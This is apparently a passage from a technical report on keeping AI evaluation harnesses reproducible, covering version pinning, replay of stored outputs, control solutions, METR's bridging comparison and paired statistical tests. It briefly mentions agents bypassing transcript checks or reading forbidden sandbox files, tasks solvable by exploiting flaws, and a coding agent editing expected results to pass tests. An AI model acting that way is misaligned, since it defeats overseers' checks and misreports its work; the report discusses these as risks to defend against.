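According to the UK AI Security Institute, *Inspect* by default saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, because saving them all takes a lot of space. It does keep the request identifiers that several major providers issue, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call. For a safety test, turning on full logging would usually be worth the extra space.

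### Task version numbers

Two different commit hashes show that the code changed somewhere, but not whether the change affects a given test. A harness with hundreds of tests may change every day while most of the tests stay the same. Maintainers therefore also give each test its own version number.

EleutherAI tells contributors to raise a task's version number for any breaking change to its configuration and to describe the change in the task's notes. Its older documentation, *lm evaluation harness*, starts the numbers at 0 and says they are meant to show which scores came from an old, buggy implementation. Inspect Evals gives a fuller list of reasons to raise its comparability number: bug fixes that affect results, and changes to the scoring, the dataset, the prompt or any parameter that influences the model's behaviour. For tasks that people have already shared, *How to create a new task*,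 from the AI agent testing non-profit METR, recommends leaving the task essentially as it is and creating a new one.

These numbers depend on a maintainer realising that a change could affect scores, and they cover only the task. According to EleutherAI's *Migration Guide*, version 0.5 of its harness replaced the scoring pipeline and the way the harness loads tasks, neither of which belongs to any single task. The package version is no better a guide to whether scores could change. Under UK AISI's *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, even corrections to scorers and dataset loading count as patches, the smallest kind of release.

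UK AISI's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to return to an old version. To run MLE-Bench, a machine-learning engineering test, at version 3-A, a user finds the commit that introduced 4-B and installs the one before it. In the worked example, GPT-4o wins a medal in 18% of the competitions under 3-A and 32% under 4-B. UK AISI plausibly attributes the lower score to the shorter time limit, but the standard errors are about 8 and 10 points, so the 14-point gap could easily be due to chance.

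The same guide says that two logs with the same task version have comparable results. This is too strong, because the two runs could have used different judges, model providers or package versions.

### A commit that did not reproduce the score

win7785, the user who could not reproduce LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from the Open LLM Leaderboard, had run the commit named on the leaderboard's information page, b281b09, with five worked examples per question. The result was 0.3563, where the board had shown 0.383.

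The harness scored MMLU by comparing probabilities, without random sampling, so randomness in the model's answers can't explain a 2.7-point gap. Staff replied that they were investigating a small discrepancy for LLaMA models, but nobody in the thread identified the cause.

The command that win7785 posted leaves several possibilities open. It loads the model from a folder on the user's own computer, so readers can't tell whether the weights and tokenizer files matched Hugging Face's. It gives no package versions, although other users were blaming a fault in how the software split text into tokens for LLaMA. It doesn't state the precision of the weights. It also processes two questions at a time, whereas the maintainers said in another thread that they always used one.

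The commit also lacked some of the leaderboard's code. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (August 2023) reported that the published harness did not produce the overall MMLU entry in the leaderboard's results files, and that averaging the subject scores gave a different number. A maintainer confirmed that Hugging Face processed the results further with its own code, and said that the displayed score was the average of the subject scores, calculated by the program behind the web page. This was the method ykoreeda had tried, and the discussion ended without explaining the discrepancy. A harness includes the code that combines the scores, so the hash of EleutherAI's code identified only part of the leaderboard's harness.

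### What an evaluator cannot freeze

Even a complete record can't keep another company's model available. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ran eight open models through one commercial provider and ranked them by how consistently they identified the rules and conditions in a prompt. Within ten weeks the provider had withdrawn four of the eight. A ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that the study's own time limit had caused this, but could not check because the provider had already retired the model.

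Sarkar could still use the stored outputs to audit the ranking without any new runs, and found that only the bottom of it was reliable. He recommends publishing the raw outputs and the date of measurement with every ranking. Because the models were open, someone with a copy of the weights could still run them, though probably on different serving software. If a model is closed, usually only the company that made it can still run it. A developer testing its own models is therefore in a better position than an outside evaluator, as long as it keeps the weights.

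Providers also replace models without changing the name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models over time on a scientific prediction task and found that one undocumented update in November 2024 changed a model's prediction error by nearly half a unit in a day. Other names are openly temporary labels for whichever model the provider currently assigns to them. When *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) collected its data in July 2026, "gemini-flash-latest" meant Gemini 3.5 Flash and "deepseek-chat" meant DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study checked that neither changed during the work and saved every call so that anyone can repeat its analysis from the saved answers.

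A dated name is better, but it doesn't stop the provider from withdrawing the model. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) was repeating an earlier experiment when Anthropic deprecated one of the models, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and had to finish its runs before the cut-off date. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that withdrawn models were the only obstacle to reproduction specific to language models, and that the others were ordinary omissions. Eight of the studies it examined did not name the model they had used, and only a third reported the temperature.

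The same applies to judges. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) points out that three popular benchmarks used GPT-4o as the judge, which OpenAI is retiring. Sprigler and colleagues closely reproduced one benchmark's original results when they could still use the same GPT-4o judge on the same models. For some newer or substituted models, scores moved by more than a point, probably because the versions now available behave differently from those first tested.

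An evaluator can keep using a judge model indefinitely by choosing an open one and saving its weights. An open judge is not necessarily worse than a closed one. Lushtaku and colleagues found that the open Gemma 4 31B and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash both scored 0.17 for agreement with human preferences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are low, although people also disagree a lot on such comparisons. Saving the weights makes a judge's behaviour easier to repeat, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

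Tasks that rely on outside websites have the same weakness. Inspect Evals had to drop a whale-recognition competition from MLE-Bench because it was no longer available. Evaluators can save copies of the pages an agent needs, but if the original task let the agent search the live web, using saved copies makes it a different and probably easier task.

Evaluators can refuse security fixes by pinning a version, but they often shouldn't. Recent release notes for *Inspect* from UK AISI list a fix that enforces user permissions when an agent reads or writes sandbox files, and another that prevents an agent's commands from bypassing the transcript and output checks. An evaluator who keeps an older version so that results stay comparable also keeps these vulnerabilities, and may be testing an agent that is much better at hacking than the harness's programmers anticipated. The fixes can also change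 scores, for instance if an agent had been solving a task by reading a file it should not have been able to open.

### Pinning preserves faults

The main objection to pinning a harness version is that it also preserves the harness's bugs. For example, Li and colleagues' harness sometimes cut the test question off the end of a long prompt until they fixed this in version 3.0. Anyone who had pinned version 2.2 would have kept scoring some answers to questions the model had not seen.

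A pinned harness can also become outdated even if it has no errors. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by finding suitable prompts and tools. Methods that suit one generation of models may not suit the next. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two prompt styles. In the cloze style, the prompt doesn't list the options and the harness scores the full answers. In the other, the prompt lists lettered options and the harness scores the letters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

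| Model | Cloze | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Suppose a team had chosen the cloze style to test GPT-NeoX-20B because the model scored more than 11 points higher with it than with the other prompt. If the team had then frozen its harness, Mixtral-8x7B would have scored almost 25 points lower than it could with the other prompt. On a test of a dangerous capability, such an underestimate makes the newer model look safer than it is. Biderman and colleagues warn that good evaluation practice can become obsolete within a year or two.

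This is a strong argument against using one version indefinitely, but not against recording which version produced a score. Pinning identifies a method without showing that the method is good. An evaluator can pin every run and still update the harness every month. Pinned records make it much easier to work out which old scores a newly discovered fault affected.

An evaluator who keeps one version for a long time, perhaps to compare this year's models with last year's, should review it on a schedule, as European drug manufacturers do with their computerised systems. The reviewer would check the release notes published since the pinned commit for fixes that affect the tests in use. They would also read some of the newest model's transcripts to see whether it runs out of steps or writes tool calls that the parser can't process. If the review reveals a problem, the evaluator can update the harness,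 test the update and measure how far scores shift.

In *Position*, presented in July 2026, Gilda and Gilda propose putting a time limit on the scores themselves. They treat a score as a claim that expires, because test questions leak into training data, and because models and their uses change. Each score should therefore be reported with what it applies to, how strong the evidence is and when it expires. They suggest that ratings by crowd workers might last for weeks and a controlled human study for months. Once a score expires, readers should treat it as uncertain rather than disproved.

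Part of their case comes from building a 3,700-line harness to compare agents on machine-learning research. They changed the format of its results 13 times in five weeks, each time because they needed a field that the old format lacked. They warn that unless the format has its own version number, analysis scripts silently compare scores from incompatible evaluations. In a hypothetical case, an early file might have a "score" field that counts only completed runs, while a later file uses the same field for all runs. A script that reads both would draw a trend line without any error message. *Inspect* logs include a format version, but this helps only if the script checks it.

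The same harness had a worse fault that made it record every script failure as a success. One part was written in Python and another in Go, and a default value in one hid the verdict calculated by the other. Ordinary software tests and inspection of the output both missed the fault, and Gilda and Gilda found it only by searching the database. Rerunning the pinned version would have given the same false successes.

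Their evidence comes from one harness, and they did not measure how quickly scores lose their value, so the suggested expiry periods are guesses. They also acknowledge that a team could rerun a test just to get a new date. An expiry date seems most useful as a deadline for reviewing the method, but a fault found before then should prompt a review immediately.

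## Regression tests for an evaluation harness

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that programmers run after each change to check whether behaviour that should stay the same has changed. They can build one in four layers, starting with exact tests that use little compute and no model, and ending with reruns of real models.

| Layer | Input | Passes if | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
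| 1. Prompt comparison | Stored test items | Every prompt is identical or has an approved difference | Edited templates, reordered examples, missing text | Scoring faults, or the effect of a new prompt |
| 2. Replay | Stored model outputs | Every changed verdict has an accepted reason | Faults in answer extraction and scoring | Faults in both versions, or changes to what the model sees or can do |
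| 3. Control solutions | Solutions known to be right or wrong | Right ones pass and wrong ones fail, every time | Broken tasks, sandboxes and verdict handling | Rejection of a correct approach that nobody included |
| 4. Reference models | A few fixed models | Scores stay within limits set in advance | Faults in serving software, or several parts interacting | Small shifts, or faults that affect only other models |

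### Layer one: comparing prompts

The old and new harnesses each build prompts for the same stored items, and a program compares the two sets of prompts character by character. If a programmer meant to change only the scoring code, both versions of each prompt should be identical.

A regression test has to compare the final text that reaches the model, including the worked examples and any tool descriptions. Li and colleagues' harness shortened long prompts after filling in the template, which removed the question. Comparing only the templates would not reveal a change at that step. A similar problem can affect multiple-choice items. Release notes from UK AISI list a fix that rejects blank answer options because they shift the letters of the other options, and the answer key can then point to the wrong one.

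The German AI company Aleph Alpha already automates this kind of test. According to *Testing*, a page about its evaluation framework, "formatter hash tests" run on every pull request (a proposed change to the code) and take about three minutes. Judging by their name, they compare hashes of formatted prompts.

A changed prompt may be an improvement, but this layer can't show how it affects scores, because that requires running the models. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, changed only the markers around the code in prompts for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. One small model gained 6.2 points and a larger one, LLaDA-8B, lost 1.4.

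### Layer two: replaying stored outputs

In a replay, the evaluator applies the new scorer to models' earlier answers and lists every item whose verdict changes. Inspect's *Scoring Workflow* describes a rescoring command that by default adds the new scores beside the old ones and writes them to a new file. The evaluator can instead overwrite the old scores, but then the log no longer contains the verdicts needed for the comparison.

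The stored text is enough for a question-and-answer test, but the scorer for an agent task often inspects files that the agent created or edited, so the evaluator also needs a saved copy of the sandbox's final state.

Many scoring faults involve trivial differences in format. Inspect's *Log Viewer* documentation warns of scorers that treat "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. Other faults are harder to anticipate. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) applied two scorers to the same stored programs. The newer one had extra checks against false passes, yet its pass rates were 0.6 to 2.6 points higher. The older scorer could not process the tests for 11 problems and scored every answer to them zero. It also treated Python's lists and tuples as equal, unlike the newer one, so each scorer passed some programs that the other failed. Neither credited any of the 70,239 samples that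 the study classed as invalid, which is some evidence that the newer scorer had not become too lenient.

### An invented example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a harness scores arithmetic problems by taking the number after the first "the answer is" in a model's reply. It misses answers written with commas, so a programmer updates it to remove commas and take the last number in the reply. The evaluator then uses the updated harness to rescore 1,000 stored replies. Verdicts change for 14 of them, and someone reads all 14.

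| Old verdict → new verdict | Answers | Reason | New verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 6 | The model wrote "1,242" and the key says 1242 | Correct |
| Wrong → right | 2 | The model answered 12, then mentioned 15, which is in the key | Mistaken |
| Right → wrong | 5 | The model correctly answered 40, then added "That leaves 3 in the box" | Mistaken |
| Right → wrong | 1 | The model first wrote the correct 40, then changed its answer to 35 | Correct |

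With $g$ verdicts changing from wrong to right, $l$ from right to wrong and $N$ answers in all, the score changes by

$$\frac{g-l}{N}=\frac{8-6}{1000}=0.2\text{ percentage points}$$

The old score was 612 out of 1,000 and the new one is 614, so anyone looking only at the total would probably approve the update. But seven of the 14 verdicts that changed are now wrong. Correcting them gives 617, provided the other 986 verdicts are right. The programmer should keep the treatment of commas, find a better rule for choosing the number, and replay the answers again.

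The reason for each change matters because its direction doesn't show whether it is an improvement. One of the six losses removed undeserved credit, and two of the eight gains gave credit for a wrong answer. The five mistaken losses might also all come from one model that often adds remarks, in which case that model's score would fall while the average barely moved. The stored answers should therefore come from several models that format answers differently.

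The 986 unchanged verdicts could include mistakes that both versions make, such as missing a number written in words, so someone should read a sample of them too. It also helps to list every reply from which the new version extracts a different number, even if both numbers are wrong, because the same fault could affect a verdict in the next batch.

Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this cancellation in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*. They tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos, each pair showing one physically possible event and one impossible one. The model judged each pair under four settings, giving 2,024 verdicts. Their harness had wrongly included padding zeros when it averaged the model's prediction errors. Correcting this changed 41 verdicts but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 48.3% to 48.5%. Of the 11 pairs whose overall result changed,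 six improved and five got worse.

A second revision, which changed how the harness used earlier video frames, raised accuracy to 51.1% although the model judged fewer pairs correctly. Accuracy counted only pairs on which most of the four settings agreed. The number of such pairs fell from 470 to 442, while the number judged correctly fell only from 228 to 226. A rule that accepts any update that doesn't lower accuracy would have approved both revisions. Huo and colleagues found the padding fault by reading the code and designed their comparison after seeing both changes, so the study doesn't show how often such a comparison would catch new faults.

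Language-model harnesses can have the same problem with the number of items counted. According to Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer counts in the total, but an answer the judge fails to grade does not. If an update moved some answers from "incorrect" to "unscored", accuracy would rise even though the model had answered no more questions correctly. A replay should therefore also list changes to and from "unscored".

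### Why replay cannot test prompts, tools or time limits

Stored answers are responses to the old prompt, so rescoring them can't show how a model would respond to a new one. With agents, one early difference can affect everything after it. Suppose a new version of a tool shows only the first 100 files in a folder, and in the stored run the agent opened the 130th. Under the new version, the agent would not have seen that file's name and might have run a different command, whose output would then have shaped its later steps. Similarly, a replay can show that a new parser recognises a tool call that the old one missed, but the log doesn't contain what the model would have done with the tool's reply.

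If an evaluator raises the step limit from 50 to 200, a stored run that stopped at step 50 doesn't show what the agent would have done next. Lowering the limit from 200 to 50 is easier to test, because the evaluator can cut the stored runs at step 50 and score the sandbox from that step, if a copy was saved. This works only if the agent was not told the limit, since an agent that knows it has 50 steps may plan differently.

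Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, builds this distinction into its version numbers. A change in the first number means users have to rerun the models, for instance because prompts, tools or time limits changed. A change in the second means only the scoring changed, so users can regrade stored results. A change in the third, for updates such as better documentation, means they can reuse the old scores.

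### Layer three: known solutions

To test an agent task without a model, a programmer can run a solution with a known verdict through the harness. The reference solution, often called an oracle, should pass, and a run that does nothing should fail. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write Terminal-Bench tasks, requires both checks. A passing oracle shows that the task is solvable, and a failing empty run shows that the tests don't pass when no work has been done. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests how agents use online services, also uses oracles as regression tests. Its oracles for all 33 tasks were run with ten random seeds each, and all 330 runs passed.

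Doing nothing is the easiest failure to detect, so the suite also needs solutions that are nearly right. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked the scoring programs of several agent benchmarks by cutting reference scripts short, dropping one line from correct patches and corrupting single output files. They also deleted a check from a scoring program, which should let at least one wrong solution pass. If none passes, the wrong solutions don't test that check. They required three repeated runs to agree, because a task that passes only some of the time is a poor control.

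A fault in Gilda and Gilda's harness made it record every script failure as a success. Their unit tests (of small pieces of code) and integration tests (of the parts together) may have missed the fault because they used only scripts that work, which would get the right verdict anyway. A control test that runs a script that exits with an error, and expects the verdict "failed", would have caught it. The test has to check the verdict that the harness finally stores, because one part of the harness had computed the right verdict before the other masked it.

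The opposite fault, a reference solution that fails, can make a model look less capable than it is. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 candidate tasks that no agent had solved. Fourteen had broken reference solutions, eight ran into infrastructure limits, four could be passed only by exploiting a flaw, and 21 had not been shown to be solvable. The other 78 seemed to be genuinely unsolved. If all 125 had been hacking tasks, a developer who counted every one as evidence of safety would have been wrong to count 47 of them.

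Controls are worth running on a schedule even when nobody edits the harness. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed after the benchmark was built, and eight that lacked the resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reported defects in 28 of 89 tasks in the same round of repairs. After the fixes, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, though their ranking hardly changed.

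A reference solution shows only that one approach passes. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* recommends accepting alternative correct solutions. In one of the repaired tasks, the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, a type of database, but the tests required code for a different system, Spark SQL. A reference solution written to satisfy the tests could have passed, while an agent that followed the instructions failed. A second solution, written by someone who has read only the instructions, would help expose such a mismatch.

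If a control runs as a plain script, it also bypasses the code that reads the model's tool calls. To test that code too, a programmer can use a mock model, a program that returns prewritten replies, to issue the reference solution's commands as tool calls. The mock model should use every format the parser is supposed to accept. This wouldn't reveal a format that nobody thought of, like the code blocks in which Gemma wrote its calls.

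### Layer four: reference models

The last layer reruns a few models whose scores under the old harness are known. Open models with saved weights are the best choice because no provider can withdraw them. The models should have middling scores, since a score that is already 0% can't drop if an update starts discarding correct answers. The evaluator sets the acceptable score range before the run, allowing for chance variation between runs.

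This layer is the only one that tests the harness together with real models and serving software, but it is the slowest. It doesn't identify the cause of a shift, so it works best after the faster layers have ruled out most explanations. ModelCloud's *Evalution* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, includes 215 regression tests that run benchmarks on GPUs.

Published scores can serve as a first check on a new harness. Xue and colleagues reran four models and compared 18 of the resulting scores with those the developers had published. The median gap was about two points, but two gaps were about 13. In one of these, Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP against a published 75.9%. Its developers had used a 378-problem version of the test, while Xue and colleagues used 500 problems. A gap like this may therefore not indicate a fault in the harness. The evaluator's own scores from the previous version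 are a better check on an update, because the problems and settings can stay the same.

Evaluators can also blame the harness for a problem caused by the reference model. Gilda and Gilda suspected a harness fault when scores in their tests repeatedly stopped at 90.5% of the best known result. The cause was an embedding model (a program that turns text into lists of numbers) that the tested model kept choosing. A control solution that scored above 90.5% would have shown sooner that the harness was not at fault.

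### What maintained frameworks test

The project page for EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness shows two automated test workflows that run on commits and pull requests, "Unit Tests" and "Tasks Modified". For an edited task, the tests download the dataset, build prompts for ten items and check basic properties, such as whether each prompt is text and whether it ends in a stray space. They don't compare the prompts with those from the previous version, so a contributor could drop the word "Choices:" and the tests would still pass. The contribution guide also asks people who submit a task to run a publicly available model and compare the results with published ones, which is a manual version of layer four.

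Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires contributors to add unit tests for non-trivial logic and run the evaluation on a few real samples, reading the transcripts where relevant. Automated tests use a mock model and simulated sandbox replies, which makes them repeatable. The suite that checks proposed changes skips slow tests, and a separate workflow runs heavy ones every night. The guide also recommends comparing results with a reference implementation and documenting any discrepancies.

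Neither guide recommends replaying stored outputs and listing the verdicts that change. This is surprising, because replay takes little compute and faults in answer extraction have caused some of the largest score changes. Storage may be one obstacle, since a project with hundreds of tests would have to keep outputs for each. Replaying a few hundred answers per test, chosen for their varied formats, would probably catch many of the faults.

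### Who sets the expected results

The expected results in layers one and two usually come from the old version of the harness. Comparing new results against them can show that something changed, but they include any errors the old version made. In layer three, a person decides what the verdict should be, so the test can find a fault that has been there from the start.

Both kinds are easy to corrupt. A programmer who sees 14 failed comparisons can make the suite pass by saving the new verdicts as the expected ones. In the invented example, this would make seven mistaken verdicts the standard for future versions, and the suite would report seven regressions when someone later fixed the mistakes.

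*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a stricter procedure for recorded tables of verdicts, such as whether an agent may perform an action. After every change, someone lists and approves the rows that differ, and explains each new expected result by the decision that led to it. For a scorer, the explanation could be as short as "the key is 1242 and the model wrote 1,242".

The programmer who made the change should supply these explanations, but someone else should approve them, as the FDA prefers for device software. That person could read each answer and the answer key without knowing which version gave which verdict. This matters most when the developer hopes for a particular score.

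Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use coding agents, but requires a human to review and test the code before submission. An agent told to make the tests pass could do so by editing the expected results, so the reviewer should check changes to those files separately from changes to the code. Keeping the old files of expected results also helps. Older copies of EleutherAI's harness put the task's version number in the name of each expected-results file, so a new version of DROP could have its own file without replacing the previous one.

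## Bridging comparisons between old and new harnesses

In a bridging comparison, an evaluator runs the same models under the old and new harness and measures how far their scores shift. This is necessary when a prompt, tool or time limit changes, because replaying stored answers can't show how a model would respond to the new version. METR published an unusually detailed bridging comparison in January 2026, after changing both its tasks and the software that runs them.

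### What METR measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of each task's successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

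METR runs each model several times on each task, records every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve gives the chance of success as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

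### Two changes at once

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also revised the definition or human completion time of 53 others. It generally removed or edited tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, a framework it built in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

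Some estimates changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. These changes reflect both the new tasks and the new framework. To separate the two effects, METR took five models it had already tested in Vivaria and ran them on the old tasks in Inspect. The table gives their horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

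| Model | Vivaria | *Inspect* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 [4.2–18.1] | 6.0 [2.8–12.4] | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [29–94] | 59 [27–114] | +5% |
| o3 | 94 [49–171] | 78 [39–150] | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 [56–247] | 164 [71–437] | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [104–1,285] | 270 [106–1,258] | −7% |

METR then used a paired t-test to compare each model's success rates task by task rather than by overall average. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, but could not say why Vivaria's scaffold suited them better.

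METR reported no significant difference for the other three, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon moved by 42 minutes and o3's by only 16. This is likely because a strong model's horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. Different verdicts on a handful of those tasks can move the horizon a lot while barely changing the average success rate.

METR also compared the two frameworks task by task, which could have exposed a task that the move had broken. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three tasks. METR found no pattern in the outliers and thinks GPT-4o and o3 account for most of the imbalance.

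Finally, METR ran three of the models on the new tasks under both frameworks. That gives four horizons for each model, again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, *Inspect* | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, *Inspect* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, the frameworks give nearly identical results. METR concludes that the new tasks and chance caused most of the overall change, and the framework a relatively small share. That seems right for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but less clear for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell by about a third when METR changed only the framework and by about as much when it changed only the tasks.

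The effect of the framework also depended on the tasks. Moving o3 to *Inspect* lowered its horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Some of this difference is probably chance, but an evaluator who had measured the shift on one set of tasks and applied it to the other would have misestimated o3's horizon.

GPT-4o's drop is also less serious than it sounds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's public data and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can move its horizon by several minutes. An evaluator should therefore look at the shift in both success rates and the published measure.

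### The models METR did not rerun

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to how the scaffold handles tool calls. Others were far from the frontier at release, so they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR ran o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks before their provider deprecated them, but only in Vivaria.

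METR did not convert the remaining estimates to the new scale. It keeps the old series on its website, labeled Time Horizon 1.0, and has since added some of the missing models to the new series, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in February 2026.

To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. In the combined series, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days, the same as before. This method assumes that the three oldest models would have done about as well under the new version. That is uncertain, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. But even if all three old estimates were double what they should be, correcting them would add only one doubling to a trend that covers about a dozen.

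For models released since 2023, where METR didn't need to join old and new results, the estimated doubling time fell noticeably, from 165 days to 131, even though most individual estimates stayed within their old confidence intervals. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### A correction that needed no new runs

In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Statisticians sometimes use regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted model. METR had been choosing $h$ and $\beta$ for each model to maximise

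$$10\,L(h,\beta)-\beta^2$$

where $L$ measures how well the curve fits the recorded passes and fails. The second term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. METR replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. METR finds its horizon by following the curve to the task length where success drops to 50%. That length is 8 hours with a slope of 1 and 9.3 hours with a shallower slope of 0.9. For a weak model, the 50% point is at a shorter length than most of the tasks, so a shallow curve makes the horizon too short. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

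METR could make this correction by recalculating from stored results, without rerunning any models. Both calculations use the same passes and fails, so the difference between them includes no chance variation from new runs. This kind of correction also works for models that nobody can run any more.

METR also used stored results to test about ten other ways of fitting the curve, and the reasonable ones lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For this model, choices made after the runs affected the horizon at least as much as changing the framework did for any of the five models in the bridging comparison.

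### Why overlapping intervals are not enough

METR noted that its new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is weak evidence that the two versions agree. In the five-model comparison, Claude Opus 4.5's old interval runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes, so its estimated horizon could have quadrupled and still fallen within that interval. GPT-4o's two intervals overlap for most of their length, yet the paired test found a significant difference.

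The intervals are so wide because METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs at random. They mainly reflect how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks. But the five models attempted the same tasks under both frameworks, so that uncertainty largely cancels out. METR cautions that the intervals overstate the variation between runs. In a note published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors similarly explains that two models' results are correlated, so the error in comparing them is smaller than their separate intervals suggest.

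For a pass-or-fail test, it is easy to calculate how much pairing helps. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ items under each harness, and the evaluator treats the two runs as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the evaluator matches the items instead, only those with different verdicts matter. Let $d$ be their share. When the true shift is zero, the standard error is

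$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 1,000 items, a pass rate of 50% and different verdicts on 6% of the items, the first formula gives 2.2 percentage points and the second gives 0.8. The unpaired comparison would need about eight times as many items to be as precise.

In the invented hacking test from earlier, a model solved 15 of 100 tasks under the old harness and 24 under the new one. Suppose it gained 12 tasks and lost three. By McNemar's test, if gains and losses were equally likely, 15 changed verdicts would split at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time, so the shift is probably real. But its size is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 15 tasks.

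A paired comparison requires a record that links each item's verdict under one harness to its verdict under the other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 outcomes for each condition but had not linked them across conditions, so it had to base its main comparison on the averages of three runs. The paper acknowledges that a paired test would have been stronger and would have needed no additional model calls.

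### Testing for equivalence

A paired test can show that two harnesses differ, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that they agree, because the test may have had too few items to detect a difference. If an evaluator approved every harness change that produced no significant difference, the smallest tests would be the easiest to pass.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any shift is small. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest shift that would not matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. The evaluator uses one test to rule out a shift above the margin and the other to rule out an equally large shift in the opposite direction. With a 5% error rate for each test, the evaluator can declare equivalence if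 the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, used this method to check its temperature setting. It ran five models at temperature zero and at their default temperatures on the same items in six languages, and calculated the difference for each item. It required the 90% interval for the average difference to lie within 0.05 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

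A comparison has four possible results because significance and equivalence are separate questions. The intervals in this table are invented, and the equivalence margin is 2 points.

| 90% interval for the shift | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 to 1.1 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.5 to 4.9 | No | Not shown |
| 2.8 to 5.6 | Yes | No |

Large tests often find a difference that is statistically significant but small enough to fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Paired tests found a difference for four models, none larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models tested for equivalence passed using a 10-point margin.

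### How many items the test needs

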